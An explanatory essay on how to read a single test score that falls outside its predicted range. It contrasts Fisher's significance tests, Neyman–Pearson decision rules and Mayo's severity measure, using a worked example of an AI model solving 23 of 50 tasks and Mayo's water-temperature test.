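# Reading a test score that falls outside its expected range when the test is run only once

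## What it means for a score to fall outside an expected range

An expected range is an interval in which someone predicted, before running a test, that the score would fall with a stated probability. People make such predictions wherever results vary. A cable maker expects a sample to break under a load between two values, and a company that builds an AI model expects it to solve roughly a certain number of tasks in a fixed set. The usual way to explain a score outside the range is to run the test again. When nobody can do that, how people interpret the single score depends on what they think probability means. Statisticians have disagreed about this since the 1920s and 1930s, when today's common testing methods appeared.

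### Three things that "range" can mean

Statisticians use several intervals that look alike but have different meanings. *Coverage Intervals* (Stoudt, Pintar and Possolo, 2021) calculates the main ones from the same sixteen measurements of the iron content of a powdered ore, which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology supplies as a reference material. The average was 67.10 per cent iron, and the 95% confidence interval for the true mean ran from 66.85 to 67.35. The true mean is fixed but unknown, and the 95% describes the method: over many repetitions, 95% of the intervals built this way would contain the true mean.

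A customer who buys one unit of the ore cares about that unit, so Stoudt and colleagues give a prediction interval for a single unit, from 66.07 to 68.14. This is about four times as wide as the confidence interval for the mean. With enough measurements, the confidence interval would shrink almost to a point, but the prediction interval can never become narrower than the variation among single results.

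A tolerance limit is a different sort of thing altogether, because somebody chooses it. UKAS's *Decision rules and statements of conformity* (2023), from the British accreditation body, has everyday examples: a product that must stay at or below 4 °C in storage, a vehicle that may weigh at most 2,200 kg. ISO/IEC's *Uncertainty of measurement* (2012), an international guide, speaks of an interval of permissible values. Such a limit predicts nothing and has no probability attached. A refrigerator at 6 °C breaks the rule even if everyone knew it was faulty, and a lorry that weighs half a tonne less than its designer calculated is a surprise but perfectly legal. (Statisticians also have a "statistical tolerance interval", which is built to contain a given share of a population, 90% of the units of ore for instance. It has nothing to do with permission, and the standard guide to measurement uncertainty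 discourages the name for that reason.)

"Expected range" here always means a prediction interval. People often use a confidence interval by mistake. Suppose a tester measures something once, computes a 95% confidence interval and expects the next measurement to fall inside it. The next measurement has its own chance error, so the difference between the two measurements varies more than either does alone, by a factor of √2. Greenland, Senn and colleagues (2016) point out in *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power* that the second estimate then falls inside the first interval only 83% of the time, even under ideal conditions. The tester would see a "surprising" score about one time in six even if nothing had changed.

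### The 50-task example

Suppose a developer is about to test a new AI model on 50 tasks, each of which the model either solves or fails. Based on earlier models, the developer expects the new one to solve each task with probability 0.30, and assumes that the results on different tasks are independent. The model takes the test once and solves 23 tasks.

Under those assumptions the number solved follows the binomial distribution, which gives the probability of exactly k successes as

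P(k) = C(50, k) × 0.30^k × 0.70^(50 − k)

where C(50, k) is the number of ways to pick k tasks out of 50. The last two factors give the probability of one particular pattern of successes and failures, and C(50, k) counts the patterns that lead to the same total. The mean is 50 × 0.30 = 15. The standard deviation, which measures the typical spread around the mean, is √(50 × 0.30 × 0.70) = √10.5, or 3.24.

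Adding up the formula over the possible counts gives a probability of 1.8% for 8 tasks or fewer and 1.2% for 23 or more. The developer's expected range is 9 to 22 tasks, which has a probability of about 97%. This is the narrowest range that leaves less than 2.5% beyond each end, and it covers more than 95% because counts are whole numbers. The observed 23 is one task above the top of the range and about two and a half standard deviations above the mean. If a hundred developers each ran one such test with an exactly right forecast, about three of them would still see a score outside the range.

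In the same case, 23 successes in 50 tasks give a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.32 to 0.61 for the success rate, which is the model's true probability of solving a task of the kind tested. The developer might also have a policy that any model with a success rate above 0.40 needs extra safeguards. That would be a tolerance limit, which is a requirement on the true value, like the specifications in UKAS's examples. The measured 46% is over the limit, but the true rate may be under it, because 0.40 lies well inside the confidence interval. A score can therefore be surprising given the forecast without settling whether the model needs extra safeguards under the policy.

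### The p-value, and what it is not

The 1.2% has a name. It is a p-value: the probability, if the test hypothesis is true, of a result at least as far from expectation as the one observed. The test hypothesis (also called the null hypothesis) is here the claim that the success rate is 0.30. Mayo and Cox (2006), in *Frequentist Statistics as a Theory of Inductive Inference*, a philosopher and a statistician writing together, ask two things of the quantity on which a p-value rests. It must grow as the data disagree more with the hypothesis, and it must have a known distribution if the hypothesis is true. The number of tasks solved does both. The sum is short:

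P(23) + P(24) + P(25) + … = 0.0067 + 0.0032 + 0.0014 + … = 0.012

This is a one-sided p-value, since it counts only scores that are too high. Also counting scores of 7 or lower, which are at least as far below 15 as 23 is above it, would give a two-sided value of 0.020. Greenland and colleagues reject the rule that the two-sided value is always the right one to use. The one-sided value suits someone who wants to know whether a model is more capable than expected.

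The calculation includes scores of 24 and 25, which did not occur, because the probability of the exact result is a poor guide to how surprising it is. Even the most likely score, 15, has a probability of only 12%, and any particular pattern of 15 successes and 35 failures has a probability of about 5 in 100 trillion. Every detailed outcome is very improbable, so, as Mayo and Cox argue, improbability alone cannot put data in conflict with a hypothesis. Some statisticians think it is a mistake to include scores that did not occur.

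The most common mistake is to read 0.012 as a 1.2% chance that the forecast was right. The calculation assumed a success rate of 0.30, so its result cannot also be the probability that this assumption is true. Suppose one developer based the forecast on two hundred earlier forecasts that had come true, and another simply guessed. A score of 23 would give 0.012 in both cases, but there would be more reason to doubt the guess.

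Saying that there is a 1.2% chance that the score was "just luck" makes the same error. Luck alone can have produced the score only if the success rate is 0.30 and every other assumption holds, so this reading also treats the p-value as a probability of the assumptions. Wasserstein and Lazar's *The ASA's Statement on p-Values*, which gives the American Statistical Association's position, rules out both readings because a p-value relates data to a hypothetical explanation and does not give the probability of that explanation. The developer also does not run a 1.2% risk of error by declaring the forecast wrong. The declaration is certainly an error if the success rate really is 0.30, and correct otherwise.

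Experienced researchers and instructors also make these mistakes. Lytsy, Johansson and colleagues (2026), in *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals*, reviewed 55 studies with more than 15,000 participants. In one of those studies, researchers showed participants six false statements about a significant result. About 80% of the methodology instructors accepted at least one, as did 90% of the research psychologists and all of the psychology students. Lytsy and colleagues add that some of the questionnaires in their review were unclear or contained errors, so the exact percentages are less reliable than the general pattern, which appeared in every group.

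### Three explanations for a small p-value

According to Mayo and Cox, a small p-value can mean that the test hypothesis is false, that the basis of the test is flawed, or that an extreme result occurred by chance. Any of these could explain the 23.

The hypothesis may be false because the model is more capable than expected, which is the possibility that matters most to the developer. If so, the score doesn't show how much more capable the model is. A model with a success rate of 0.46 would solve 23 or more of the tasks slightly more than half the time, and one with a rate of 0.40 would still do so nearly a quarter of the time.

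A flawed basis covers more cases than the other headings. The tasks and their answers may have leaked into the model's training text. The model would then do well on these 50 tasks without being any better at tasks of this kind, so its success rate on such tasks could still be 0.30. Or the forecast may have been bad, perhaps because it was based on an older and harder set of tasks. That case doesn't fit neatly under one heading, because the hypothesis of 0.30 is false, but the error was in the forecast and the model is no more capable than the developer should have expected.

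Mayo and Cox single out the flaw of underestimating the real variation, which can happen when the tester treats results as independent but they are not. Suppose that the 50 tasks come in ten families of five, and that in about half the families the model either solves all five tasks or fails all five. The mean is still 15, but the standard deviation rises from 3.24 to 5.6, and a score of 23 or more turns up roughly one time in ten. Such a score can fall outside the expected range without any change in the model's overall ability, because the range was too narrow.

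Selective reporting can also make a p-value misleading. If a developer ran twenty such tests and every forecast was correct, there would still be about a 22% chance of at least one p-value as low as 0.012. If the developer then reported only that test, readers could not tell that the figure was unremarkable. Greenland and colleagues note more generally that a p-value tests all the assumptions behind it together, including those about how the analyst chose what to report, and that a small p-value does not show which assumption failed.

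The remaining possible explanation is extreme chance. In that case, the success rate is 0.30, the tasks are clean, the range was right, and an event with a probability of 1.2% happened. The score alone can't show whether luck produced it. The explanations can also combine. A model with a success rate of 0.36, modestly better than forecast, would reach 23 or more about 9% of the time, so it would need some luck, but much less.

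### What a second run would add

A second run would normally help show whether the first score was luck. A second score near 15 would suggest that it was, while one near 23 would make luck very hard to believe. If the success rate is 0.30 and the test is sound, the chance of scoring 23 or more is 1.2% on any one run and about 1.5 in 10,000 on both of two independent runs.

Different ways of repeating the test rule out different explanations for the score. Giving the model the same 50 tasks again does not expose a leak, because leaked answers help as much the second time as the first. Fresh tasks of the same kind, which the developer has kept out of the training text, would expose it, because the advantage from the leak would disappear while real capability would remain. But if the forecast was based on a harder set of tasks, the model would still beat it on the fresh ones. To detect that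 problem, the tester would also have to run the earlier models on the fresh tasks.

Some of these experiments may not be feasible for an AI model, which leaves the developer with only the score of 23, the forecast and whatever else is known about the test. People who agree on all the figures above still interpret that score differently. Ronald Fisher, who made the p-value a standard tool, took a small p-value as evidence against the test hypothesis in the particular case. Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson wanted a rule, fixed before the test, that would keep wrong decisions rare over many uses. Error statisticians, most prominently Mayo, accept a claim only to the extent that the test would probably have exposed it if it were false. Bayesians compare how probable the score is under rival hypotheses and update their prior beliefs. Those who treat the range as a forecast compare the score with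 everything the forecaster predicted, including the forecaster's own uncertainty, or ask how much a bet against the forecast would have paid.

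## Fisher's significance test and the Neyman–Pearson test

Fisher, Neyman and Pearson would have agreed on every number in the 50-task example. But Fisher believed that such a calculation can supply evidence about the particular case being tested, and Neyman denied it. Pearson worked out the decision rule with Neyman but never quite accepted Neyman's account of it. They were still arguing in the mid-1950s, more than twenty years after the rule was first published.

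### Fisher's disjunction

Fisher's argument is that when data are rare under a hypothesis H, at least one of two things is true. The lecture slides *How a (radical) Subjectivist can revise a statistical model* state it as "either H is false or something rare has occurred." For the developer, either the success rate is not 0.30 or the model had the kind of luck that occurs about 12 times in a thousand.

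This argument is attractive because the developer does not have to say how plausible the forecast was beforehand, what the success rate might be instead, or how serious a mistake would be. Logic alone cannot determine which half of the disjunction is true, but Fisher thought that the rarer the luck would have to be, the more reluctant a rational person should be to believe in it. Inman (1994), in *Karl Pearson and R. A. Fisher on Statistical Tests*, quotes his late description of the significance level as a "measure of the rational grounds for the disbelief" in the hypothesis. Fisher did not mean the probability that the hypothesis is false. In a 1955 letter, he wrote that a test changes the investigator's attitude to the hypothesis but leads to no probability statement about the real world.

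Fisher (1956) explained the calculation in *Mathematics of a Lady Tasting Tea*, a reprinted chapter from the 1930s. His example was an experiment on a lady who claimed she could taste whether the milk or the tea had gone into the cup first. The experimenter prepares eight cups, four of each kind, and serves them in random order. The lady knows there are four of each and has to sort them into the two sets. There are 70 ways to choose four cups from eight, so someone without this ability would get them all right once in 70 trials, or 1.4% of the time.

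Suppose the lady gets three cups of each sort right and one of each wrong. Of the 70 ways to choose the cups, 16 give this score. Fisher added the one way of getting everything right, which makes 17 in 70, or 24%, and judged that such a score was no evidence of ability. He justified the addition by imagining the two chances swapped, so that a guesser had one chance in 70 of getting three right and 16 in 70 of getting four right. Three right would then be rare, but a guesser would often do better, so its rarity could not count in the lady's favour. The developer's p-value includes scores above 23 for the same reason.

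Fisher also cared about where the probabilities come from. If every milk-first cup had sugar in it and no other cup did, a taster who noticed only the sugar would sort the cups perfectly half the time, and the figure of 1 in 70 would be wrong. Serving the cups in random order prevents this, because the experimenter then physically introduces the chance. The developer in the 50-task example only assumed that results on different tasks are independent, without randomizing anything, so the 1.2% is only as reliable as that assumption. Drawing the 50 tasks at random from a large pool would have given the figure a much firmer basis.

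### One significant result is not a demonstration

Fisher left the threshold to the experimenter, though he called 5% usual and convenient. A researcher who adopts it ignores every result that fails to reach it, but a result that does reach it isn't necessarily proof of anything. Fisher wrote that "no isolated experiment, however significant in itself, can suffice" to demonstrate a natural phenomenon, because a one-in-a-million result will still occur at its expected frequency, however surprised we are that it happens to us.

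Fisher held that demonstrating a phenomenon takes what he called a reliable method of procedure, meaning that researchers know how to conduct an experiment that will rarely fail to give a significant result. He had made the same point in 1929, in a passage that Inman quotes. There he also denied that researchers who work at the 5% level are content to be deceived once in every twenty experiments, since they use the level only to decide what to ignore.

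Fisher saw an isolated significant result as a reason to investigate further, so people who cite him when they treat a single p-value below 0.05 as a discovery are misreading him. The further experiments don't all have to succeed individually. If the lady took the eight-cup test ten times and sorted the cups perfectly only twice, Fisher would still count the series as significant, because a guesser would have two or more perfect sessions less than 1% of the time. But all ten sessions must be counted, including the eight with mistakes. A developer with only one score can't use this method because it requires a series of results.

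### A rule with known error rates

Neyman and Pearson (1933), in *On the Problem of the most Efficient Tests of Statistical Hypotheses*, doubted that a small probability could provide even this much evidence in a particular case. They discussed an example from the French mathematician Joseph Bertrand, who had asked whether a few stars that lie close together in the sky form a real system, given the tiny probability of such a grouping by chance. Bertrand thought that no test of this kind could give a reliable answer, and Neyman and Pearson agreed as far as any particular group of stars was concerned.

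Neyman and Pearson proposed instead that a researcher adopt a rule, such as "reject the hypothesis if the score is above a certain value, otherwise accept it". The researcher can often prove that following the rule will not lead to error too often in the long run. But Neyman and Pearson wrote that such a rule "tells us nothing as to whether in a particular case H is ...", where H is the hypothesis.

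A test can reject a true hypothesis, which is called an "error of the first kind" or a false alarm. It can also accept a false one, which is called an "error of the second kind" or a miss. The power of a test is the probability that it rejects the hypothesis when a stated alternative is true, so it equals one minus the probability of a miss. Calculating power therefore requires specifying the alternative.

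In the 50-task example, suppose that before the test the developer decides to reject the forecast of 0.30 if the model solves 23 tasks or more. If the success rate really is 0.30, this rule raises a false alarm with probability 0.012. If the rate is 0.50, it rejects the forecast with probability 0.76 and misses the change with probability 0.24. The developer could also have chosen another cut-off:

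| Reject the forecast at | False alarm (rate 0.30) | Power (rate 0.40) | Power (rate 0.50) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21 or more | 0.048 | 0.44 | 0.90 |
| 23 or more | 0.012 | 0.23 | 0.76 |
| 25 or more | 0.002 | 0.10 | 0.56 |

With a fixed number of tasks, the developer can make false alarms rarer only by missing more real changes. Neyman and Pearson compared this trade-off to Laplace's problem of how many votes a court should need to convict a prisoner. Whether it is worse to convict an innocent man or to acquit a guilty one depends on the punishment and on the danger from released criminals. The investigator can use mathematics to control the two risks, but has to decide how to balance them.

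The guarantee holds only if the developer follows the rule, so the developer has to choose the cut-off before seeing the score. A developer who sees the score first and then sets the cut-off there will reject every time, so the error rate calculated for that cut-off is not the developer's actual error rate. The false alarm rate also depends on how the developer planned to treat low scores. It is 3.1% if the developer planned to reject the forecast for any score outside the expected range of 9 to 22, and 1.2% if the developer planned to reject it only for high scores.

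A strict reading of the rule also discards information. Mayo (1992) points out in *Did Pearson Reject the Neyman-Pearson Philosophy of Statistics?* that a result just over the boundary and one several standard deviations beyond it produce the same report, "reject", with the same error rate. Fisher's p-value, by contrast, would fall from 0.012 for a score of 23 to about 1 in 100,000 for a score of 30.

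### Inductive behaviour

Neyman (1957) developed the rule into a philosophy in *"Inductive Behavior" as a Basic Concept of Philosophy of Science*. He argued that the last step in research that ends with a test is a decision, not an inference. He divided the closing phase of an investigation into three activities, in which the scientist thinks up hypotheses, works out what would follow from each, and then decides how to act. He considered the second activity entirely deductive reasoning and the third "an act of will".

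Neyman's best example came from Fisher's own textbook. Fisher had analysed some breeding experiments on mice, found a p-value below 0.01, and concluded that the departures from the expected proportions were not due to chance. Neyman replied that this does not follow, because even if the mice had conformed exactly to the hypothesis, a p-value that low would turn up about once in a hundred such experiments. In Neyman's view, Fisher had taken a calculated risk by deciding to act as if the hypothesis were false, perhaps until someone did new experiments. Karl Pearson, Egon's father and an old enemy of Fisher's, had gone further in 1935 and argued that only data which a hypothesis makes impossible can definitely refute it.

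Neyman used the term "inductive behaviour" for adjusting what we do to what we have observed. He did not think action had to follow belief. He was convinced that his holiday flight would not crash, yet he bought insurance because of the consequences if it did. A developer could likewise add safeguards after a score of 23 while still thinking the forecast was probably right.

There can also be no universal significance level. Neyman suggested a level of perhaps 0.001 where a false alarm has grave consequences. He thought 0.02 or 0.05 might be better where a strict level would leave the test with little chance of detecting an important departure. He objected to the automatic use of 0.01 in Fisher's textbook. This criticism of the textbook is fair, but it is less fair to Fisher's advice elsewhere that readers choose their own threshold and wait for an experiment that rarely fails to reach it.

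### What counts as surprising without an alternative

Fisher's test involves only one hypothesis, which his critics considered its deepest fault. Bertrand had asked how to define the peculiarity that chance supposedly cannot produce. Every set of data is peculiar in some respect. Suppose the developer notices in the results that the model solved nine of the ten geometry tasks. If the model's success rate is 0.30, the probability of solving nine or more out of ten is about 1 in 7,000. But there are a great many ways to pick ten tasks out of 50, and someone who looks for a striking group after the test is sure to find one.

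Choosing the feature in advance doesn't fully solve the problem. Suppose one rule rejects the forecast at 23 or more, and another rejects it only at exactly 22. If the forecast is right, they raise false alarms almost equally often, 1.2% and 1.3% of the time, so the hypothesis of 0.30 alone gives no reason to consider the second rule worse. To see why the second rule is absurd, one has to consider how it performs if the model is better than forecast. At a success rate of 0.50, its power is 0.08, compared with 0.76 for the first rule.

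Pearson responded by making the alternatives part of the test, an idea of his own that he called the "original heresy". In Mayo's account of his steps, the statistician first lists the results that could have occurred, then orders them into classes, each of which inclines us more than the last to reject the hypothesis in favour of the alternatives. Only after that does the statistician calculate how often results beyond each boundary would occur if the hypothesis were true. A result counts as surprising if some rival hypothesis would account for it better.

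Neyman and Pearson proved how to do this in the best possible way when there is one definite alternative. For a given false alarm rate, the test with the greatest power rejects the hypothesis for those results that are most probable under the alternative relative to the hypothesis. In the 50-task example, compare a rate of 0.50 with the forecast of 0.30. Each extra task solved multiplies the ratio of the two probabilities by

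(0.50 / 0.30) × (0.70 / 0.50) = 7/3, or about 2.3

so the results that favour the alternative most are the highest scores, and the best rule is to reject from some cut-off upwards. For any other alternative above 0.30 the factor is different but still greater than one, and the best rule has the same form. The developer therefore only has to say "more capable", and need not say by how much. If the alternatives include less capable models as well, no single rule is best against all of them.

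Fisher maintained in the tea chapter that an error of the second kind "has no meaning" for tests of significance, since the only available probabilities follow from the null hypothesis. Neyman (1956), in *Note on an Article by Sir Ronald Fisher*, agreed that nobody can calculate the probability of such an error from the null hypothesis alone, but concluded that a problem without stated alternatives is incomplete. He also criticized Fisher's first design for the tea experiment, saying that the experimenter had not made clear what he hoped to discover.

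In practice Fisher relied on alternatives without naming them. He counted high scores in the tea experiment because he was looking for ability, and he noted that a larger experiment with twelve cups would be more "sensitive", since the lady could then confuse one pair and still reach significance. He wanted experiments that rarely fail to reach significance, which amounts to wanting high power. The 50-task test does not meet this standard even for a success rate of 0.50, because it would fail to reach 23 about a quarter of the time. A test with 100 tasks and a cut-off of 41 would have about the same false alarm rate and a power of 0.97. The missing alternative weakens Fisher's argument only a little for a developer who chose the total score beforehand and was watching for a more capable model, but far more for anyone who picks out a feature after seeing the results.

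### Factories and science

In *Statistical methods and Scientific Induction*, Fisher (1955) complained that others had reinterpreted his tests as "some kind of acceptance procedure", and he blamed mathematicians with no personal contact with the natural sciences. Acceptance procedures come from industry, where a buyer might test a few bolts from each batch and then accept the batch or send it back. A rule with known error rates suits this work well because the batches keep coming, the buyer knows roughly what each mistake costs, and the decision has to be made right away.

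Fisher thought a scientist's position was different. A scientist wants to learn whether something is true, can leave the question open, and may change their mind. Fisher compared his opponents to Russians who expected pure science to serve a five-year plan, and he thought that Americans, with their organised technology, were just as likely to confuse drawing correct conclusions with speeding up production or saving money. He also attacked the idea of "repeated sampling from the same population", on which the error rates depend.

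Fisher's objection to the word "accept" is strong. In 1935 he had written to *Nature* that tests can reject hypotheses but can never establish them as certain, so only people who misunderstand the tests commit errors of the second kind. For example, if the model had solved 15 tasks, the developer could not have concluded that its success rate was 0.30. But researchers do act on results that are not significant, and Neyman had pointed out that Fisher did too. Fisher and his colleagues had recommended field trials with only one to three repetitions. If such a trial showed no significant interaction between two fertilisers, they presented the results as if there were none. Neyman had calculated that even a trial with three repetitions could miss real interactions often enough to be seriously misleading. He noted with pleasure that Fisher was later considering six repetitions.

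Pearson (1955), in *Statistical Concepts in Their Relation to Reality*, answered the charge about factories. He saw no reason to think there is one best way to connect mathematical theory with ordinary rational thought. He wrote that the ideas had not come from Russia. Some of the first occurred to him as he sat on a gate overlooking an experimental blackcurrant plot, looking for a way to express what a scientist needs from a test. He and Neyman noticed the likeness to acceptance sampling only later. He agreed with Fisher that a test is a means of learning, and wrote that "inductive behaviour" was Neyman's field rather than his. Mayo takes this as evidence that Pearson rejected the philosophy that bears his name. She adds that in his own work on isolated investigations he reported p-values and refused to follow an automatic rule.

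Relations had been less hostile at the start. Fisher refereed the 1933 paper for the Royal Society and recommended publication (Fisher, 1932, *Referee's report by Ronald Aylmer Fisher*). The catalogue summary of his report reads "a considerable advance".

### What the developer may say after 23 of 50

Following Fisher, the developer can say that the score is significant at the 5% level, and that either the forecast or an assumption behind it is wrong, or an event with a probability of 1.2% has occurred. The score is a reason to doubt the forecast and to investigate. The developer can't claim to have established that the model is more capable than expected, because nobody has an experiment that rarely fails to show it. Having only one run doesn't weaken the p-value, but the developer can't repeat the test, which Fisher thought would turn a significant result into a demonstration.

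On Neyman's view the developer can go further in one respect. If the cut-off of 23 was set before the test, the developer rejects under the rule and may act as though the success rate is above 0.30. No second run is needed, because the rule applies to a single run. The developer may also report error rates of 1.2% for a false alarm and 24% for missing a success rate of 0.50. Neither Neyman nor Fisher allows the developer to state the probability that this particular rejection is correct.

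The action also has to match the hypothesis the developer rejected. If a policy requires extra safeguards above 0.40, rejecting 0.30 does not settle whether the policy applies. To reject 0.40 with a false alarm rate below 5%, the developer would need a score of at least 27.

Neyman and Pearson both thought that the inquiry should continue after a rejection. In a 1928 paper, they warned against discarding a hypothesis before ruling out an error in the observation or the record, or an outside factor that the investigator believed was under control. Mayo attributes this passage largely to Pearson, but Neyman took a similar approach in his research on galaxies. When his group's model disagreed with photographs of the sky, they tried it again with different assumptions about errors of observation, although this required a new programme of observations. The developer can check for some of these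 problems without rerunning the test, by looking for scoring mistakes and searching the model's training text for the test's tasks.

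## The error-statistical view: how severely a claim has been tested

After a score of 23, the developer can reject the forecast of 0.30 but still doesn't know whether the success rate is 0.31 or 0.46. Neither a small p-value nor a rejection under a Neyman–Pearson rule settles that. Mayo, in work with Cox and the economist Aris Spanos, has tried to settle it using the same error probabilities. She calls this approach error statistics.

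### From error rates to the particular case

Neyman justified a test by how rarely it would mislead people over many uses. Mayo and Spanos (2011), in *Error Statistics*, accept this reasoning for some purposes, such as deciding whether to send back a shipment of bolts. But a scientist usually wants to know what is true of one phenomenon, and it isn't obvious why a test's error rates in other applications should matter to that. Mayo and Spanos think these error rates matter because they show which mistakes the test can detect.

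Mayo and Cox explain the idea with weighing scales. Suppose several well-calibrated scales all show that a person's weight has hardly changed. We conclude that the person has gained almost no weight, within the limits of what the scales can detect. We believe this because these scales would have shown a gain if there had been one. Reasoning this way will also rarely lead us wrong in the long run, but that is not why we believe the conclusion about this person. Mayo and Cox treat a significance test as the same sort of measuring instrument. Statisticians calibrate it by calculating how it would behave in repeated use.

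They turn this into a "frequentist principle of evidence". Under this principle, data are strong evidence against a hypothesis if and only if a result closer to what the hypothesis predicts would have occurred with high probability had the hypothesis been correct. For the developer, that probability is 1 − 0.012, or about 0.99.

The principle also applies to scores inside the expected range. A p-value that is not small is evidence against a departure of a given size only if a departure that large would probably have produced a smaller p-value. Suppose the model had solved 15 tasks, exactly as forecast. A model with a success rate of 0.40 would solve more than 15 about 90% of the time, so the developer would have good evidence that the rate is below 0.40. The evidence that it is below 0.35 would be weaker, because a model with a rate of 0.35 would solve more than 15 only 72% of the time.

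Mayo, in *Severe Testing* (2025), states the general requirement in two parts. For data to warrant a claim,

- the claim must agree with the data, and
- with high probability, the claim would not have passed the test so well if it were false.

The probability in the second condition is the severity of the test the claim has passed. Mayo takes the word "severity" from the philosopher Karl Popper, who thought scientists should try to refute their theories. In her view, he never worked out how to measure how severe an attempt was. Error statisticians calculate severity from a statistical model.

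Severity describes how well these data have tested a claim, not how probable the claim is, and its calculation uses no prior probability. Mayo's *Insevere Tests of Severe Testing (iv)* (2022) points out that a particular set of data can test a claim badly even when the claim is true and everyone knows it. Mayo also writes that it is a mistake to speak of the severity of a test by itself, because the same test and the same result can give one claim a high severity and another a low one.

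### The water-temperature test

Mayo's standard example is a test of whether the mean temperature of a body of water is above 150 degrees Fahrenheit. The testers take 100 measurements. Single measurements have a known standard deviation of 10 degrees, so the standard error of their average is 10/√100, or 1 degree. The testers will reject the hypothesis "at most 150" if the average is 152 or more, which would happen about 2% of the time if the true mean were 150. The average is 152.

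The claim "above 150" therefore has a severity of about 0.98. To find the severity of "above 151", Mayo supposes that this claim is only just false, with a true mean of exactly 151, and calculates how often the average would then fit the claim no better than it did:

P(average ≤ 152, if the true mean is 151) = P(Z ≤ 1) = 0.84

where Z is the distance from the true mean in standard errors, which follows the normal distribution. If the true mean were lower than 151, an average of 152 or less would be even more probable, so 0.84 is the least favourable figure. For "above 153" the same calculation gives

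P(average ≤ 152, if the true mean is 153) = P(Z ≤ −1) = 0.16

If the water were at 153 degrees, 84% of such samples would average above 152. An average of 152 is therefore poor evidence that the water is hotter than 153 degrees.

Mayo wants testers to report at least one claim that their data do not warrant. As a benchmark, she uses the claim that the true value is higher than the observed one (here, above 152), which has a severity of 0.5. By reporting that the data do not warrant this claim, testers warn readers not to take the observed value as a lower limit for the true value.

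### How severely the 23 tests each claim

The developer can do the same for the success rate, after deciding how to treat a score of exactly 23. Temperature varies continuously, so it makes no difference whether Mayo counts averages below 152 or averages up to and including 152. With whole numbers of tasks it does. Mayo and Cox's principle refers to a less discordant result, so only scores of 22 or fewer count as a worse fit here. (If 23 counted too, the severity of "above 0.40" would be 0.84 instead of 0.77.)

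The severity of "above 0.40" is thus the probability that a model with a success rate of exactly 0.40 solves 22 tasks or fewer. For comparison, the table also shows results of 30 of 50 tasks and 333 of 1,000.

| Claim about the success rate | 23 of 50 | 30 of 50 | 333 of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| above 0.30 | 0.99 | over 0.999 | 0.99 |
| above 0.35 | 0.93 | over 0.999 | 0.12 |
| above 0.40 | 0.77 | 0.997 | under 0.001 |
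| above 0.46 | 0.44 | 0.97 | under 0.001 |

A score of 23 supports the claim that the model is better than forecast much more strongly than the claim that its true success rate is above 0.46, the share of tasks it solved. The test did little to check the second claim.

The other columns show why neither a rejection nor a p-value is enough by itself. A strict Neyman–Pearson rule rejects for scores of both 23 and 30, although 30 supports a much larger departure from the forecast. A score of 333 in 1,000 has the same p-value as 23 in 50, about 0.012, but it is evidence only of a small improvement, because a test with 1,000 tasks is sensitive enough to detect one. Mayo and Cox warn that if a small departure would often produce a p-value this low, the p-value is not evidence of a larger one.

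### From an indication to evidence

All these figures assume that the binomial model describes the test correctly. Mayo calls the result only an "indication" of severity until someone has checked the model's assumptions. An audit must also check for selection, meaning data-dependent choices that made an impressive result easier to find.

The severity calculation assumes that the task results are independent, which is an obvious assumption to check. Suppose, as before, that the tasks come in ten families of five, and that in half the families the model solves either all the tasks or none. The severity of the claim "above 0.30" then falls from 0.99 to 0.90, and that of "above 0.40" from 0.77 to 0.66.

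The developer can look for such clumping without running the test again, because the one run produced 50 separate results as well as a total. If the results are independent and the success rate is 0.46, the model has about a 7% chance of solving all or none of the tasks in a given family, so on average this should happen in fewer than one of the ten families. Clumping as strong as in the example would produce about five such families. Milder clumping could easily go unnoticed with so few families. The principle of evidence applies to this check too, so if the check would probably have missed a problem, finding none is not much reassurance.

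A developer who finds clumping may change the statistical model. Mayo and Cox object to analysts who try several models and keep the one that gives the smallest p-value, because this raises the chance of a false alarm. They don't object to changing a model when the data show that one of its assumptions is wrong, because that change makes the p-value more relevant.

Selection can be a more serious problem. Mayo describes the head of a drug company who gets disappointing results from a trial and orders the analysts to keep dividing up the patients, by characteristics such as sex or employment history, until some group appears to benefit. If that fails, they try other measures of benefit. The resulting claim agrees with the data, but a search like this would probably have found a benefit somewhere even if the drug did nothing. In a simpler case from Mayo and Cox, an investigator runs 20 independent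 tests and reports only the smallest p-value. If there are no real effects, the chance that at least one test reaches the 5% level is 64%.

The same applies if the developer's 23 was the most striking of twenty scores. Even if every forecast is right, there is a 22% chance of at least one such score, which lowers the severity of the claim "above 0.30" from 0.99 to 0.78.

A search can also strengthen the evidence. Mayo and Cox contrast the 20 tests with a search through a DNA database for a match with a criminal. Each person the investigators exclude makes a later match more convincing, because they already know that the DNA came from someone, and false matches are rare. A developer who looks for the cause of a high score by excluding one explanation after another is in a similar position only if the score had a cause other than luck.

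An audit of the statistics also can't show that the score measured what the developer intended. Mayo lists the step from a statistical result to a substantive claim as a separate source of error. If the answers had leaked into the training text, the model would probably have scored well whether or not it was more capable. The claim that it is more capable would then have passed with very low severity, whatever the binomial calculation gave.

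### The dispute over the default state

In *A Bayesian perspective on severity*, van Dongen, Sprenger and Wagenmakers (2022) agree that severe testing matters but reject Mayo's way of measuring it. Their main counterexample varies the water test, in which a cooling system is leaking hot water into an ecosystem and a temperature of 153 degrees would be an emergency. In their version, the normal temperature is 100 degrees instead of 150, and the testers change their hypothesis to match. The average is still 152, and the severity of "above 153" is still 0.16. But the water is now about 50 degrees hotter than normal and almost at the emergency level, so it clearly calls for countermeasures. Van Dongen and colleagues conclude that any theory of severe testing must take account of the normal or default state of affairs, which Mayo's measure leaves out.

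Mayo replies that the default is part of the test, since the testers measure the distance of the average from it. An average about 50 standard errors above 100 would refute the hypothesis that the temperature is 100 and make her suspect that the measuring apparatus was faulty, but it would not show that the temperature is above 153. Someone who infers "above 153" from any average of 152 or more would do so 84% of the time when the water is at exactly 153, and would be wrong each time. She also argues that if the data's poor fit with 100 counted in favour of 153, it would also count in favour of 154. She calls this mistake "non-exhaustive contrastivism", which means treating data as good evidence for one hypothesis because they fit another much worse, when the two are not the only possibilities.

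A reader who commented on Mayo's 2022 post drew a good distinction between acting on a reading and testing a claim. Faced with such an extreme departure from normal, the reader would stop worrying about severity and seek shelter, but would still deny that anyone had properly tested "above 153". The decision to act depends on how bad an emergency would be and how close the water may be to one. Severity measures neither, and Mayo says that the choice of action is a separate matter. The default also seems to be the wrong thing to add to support "above 153", because knowing that the water is normally at 100 degrees makes such a high temperature harder to believe.

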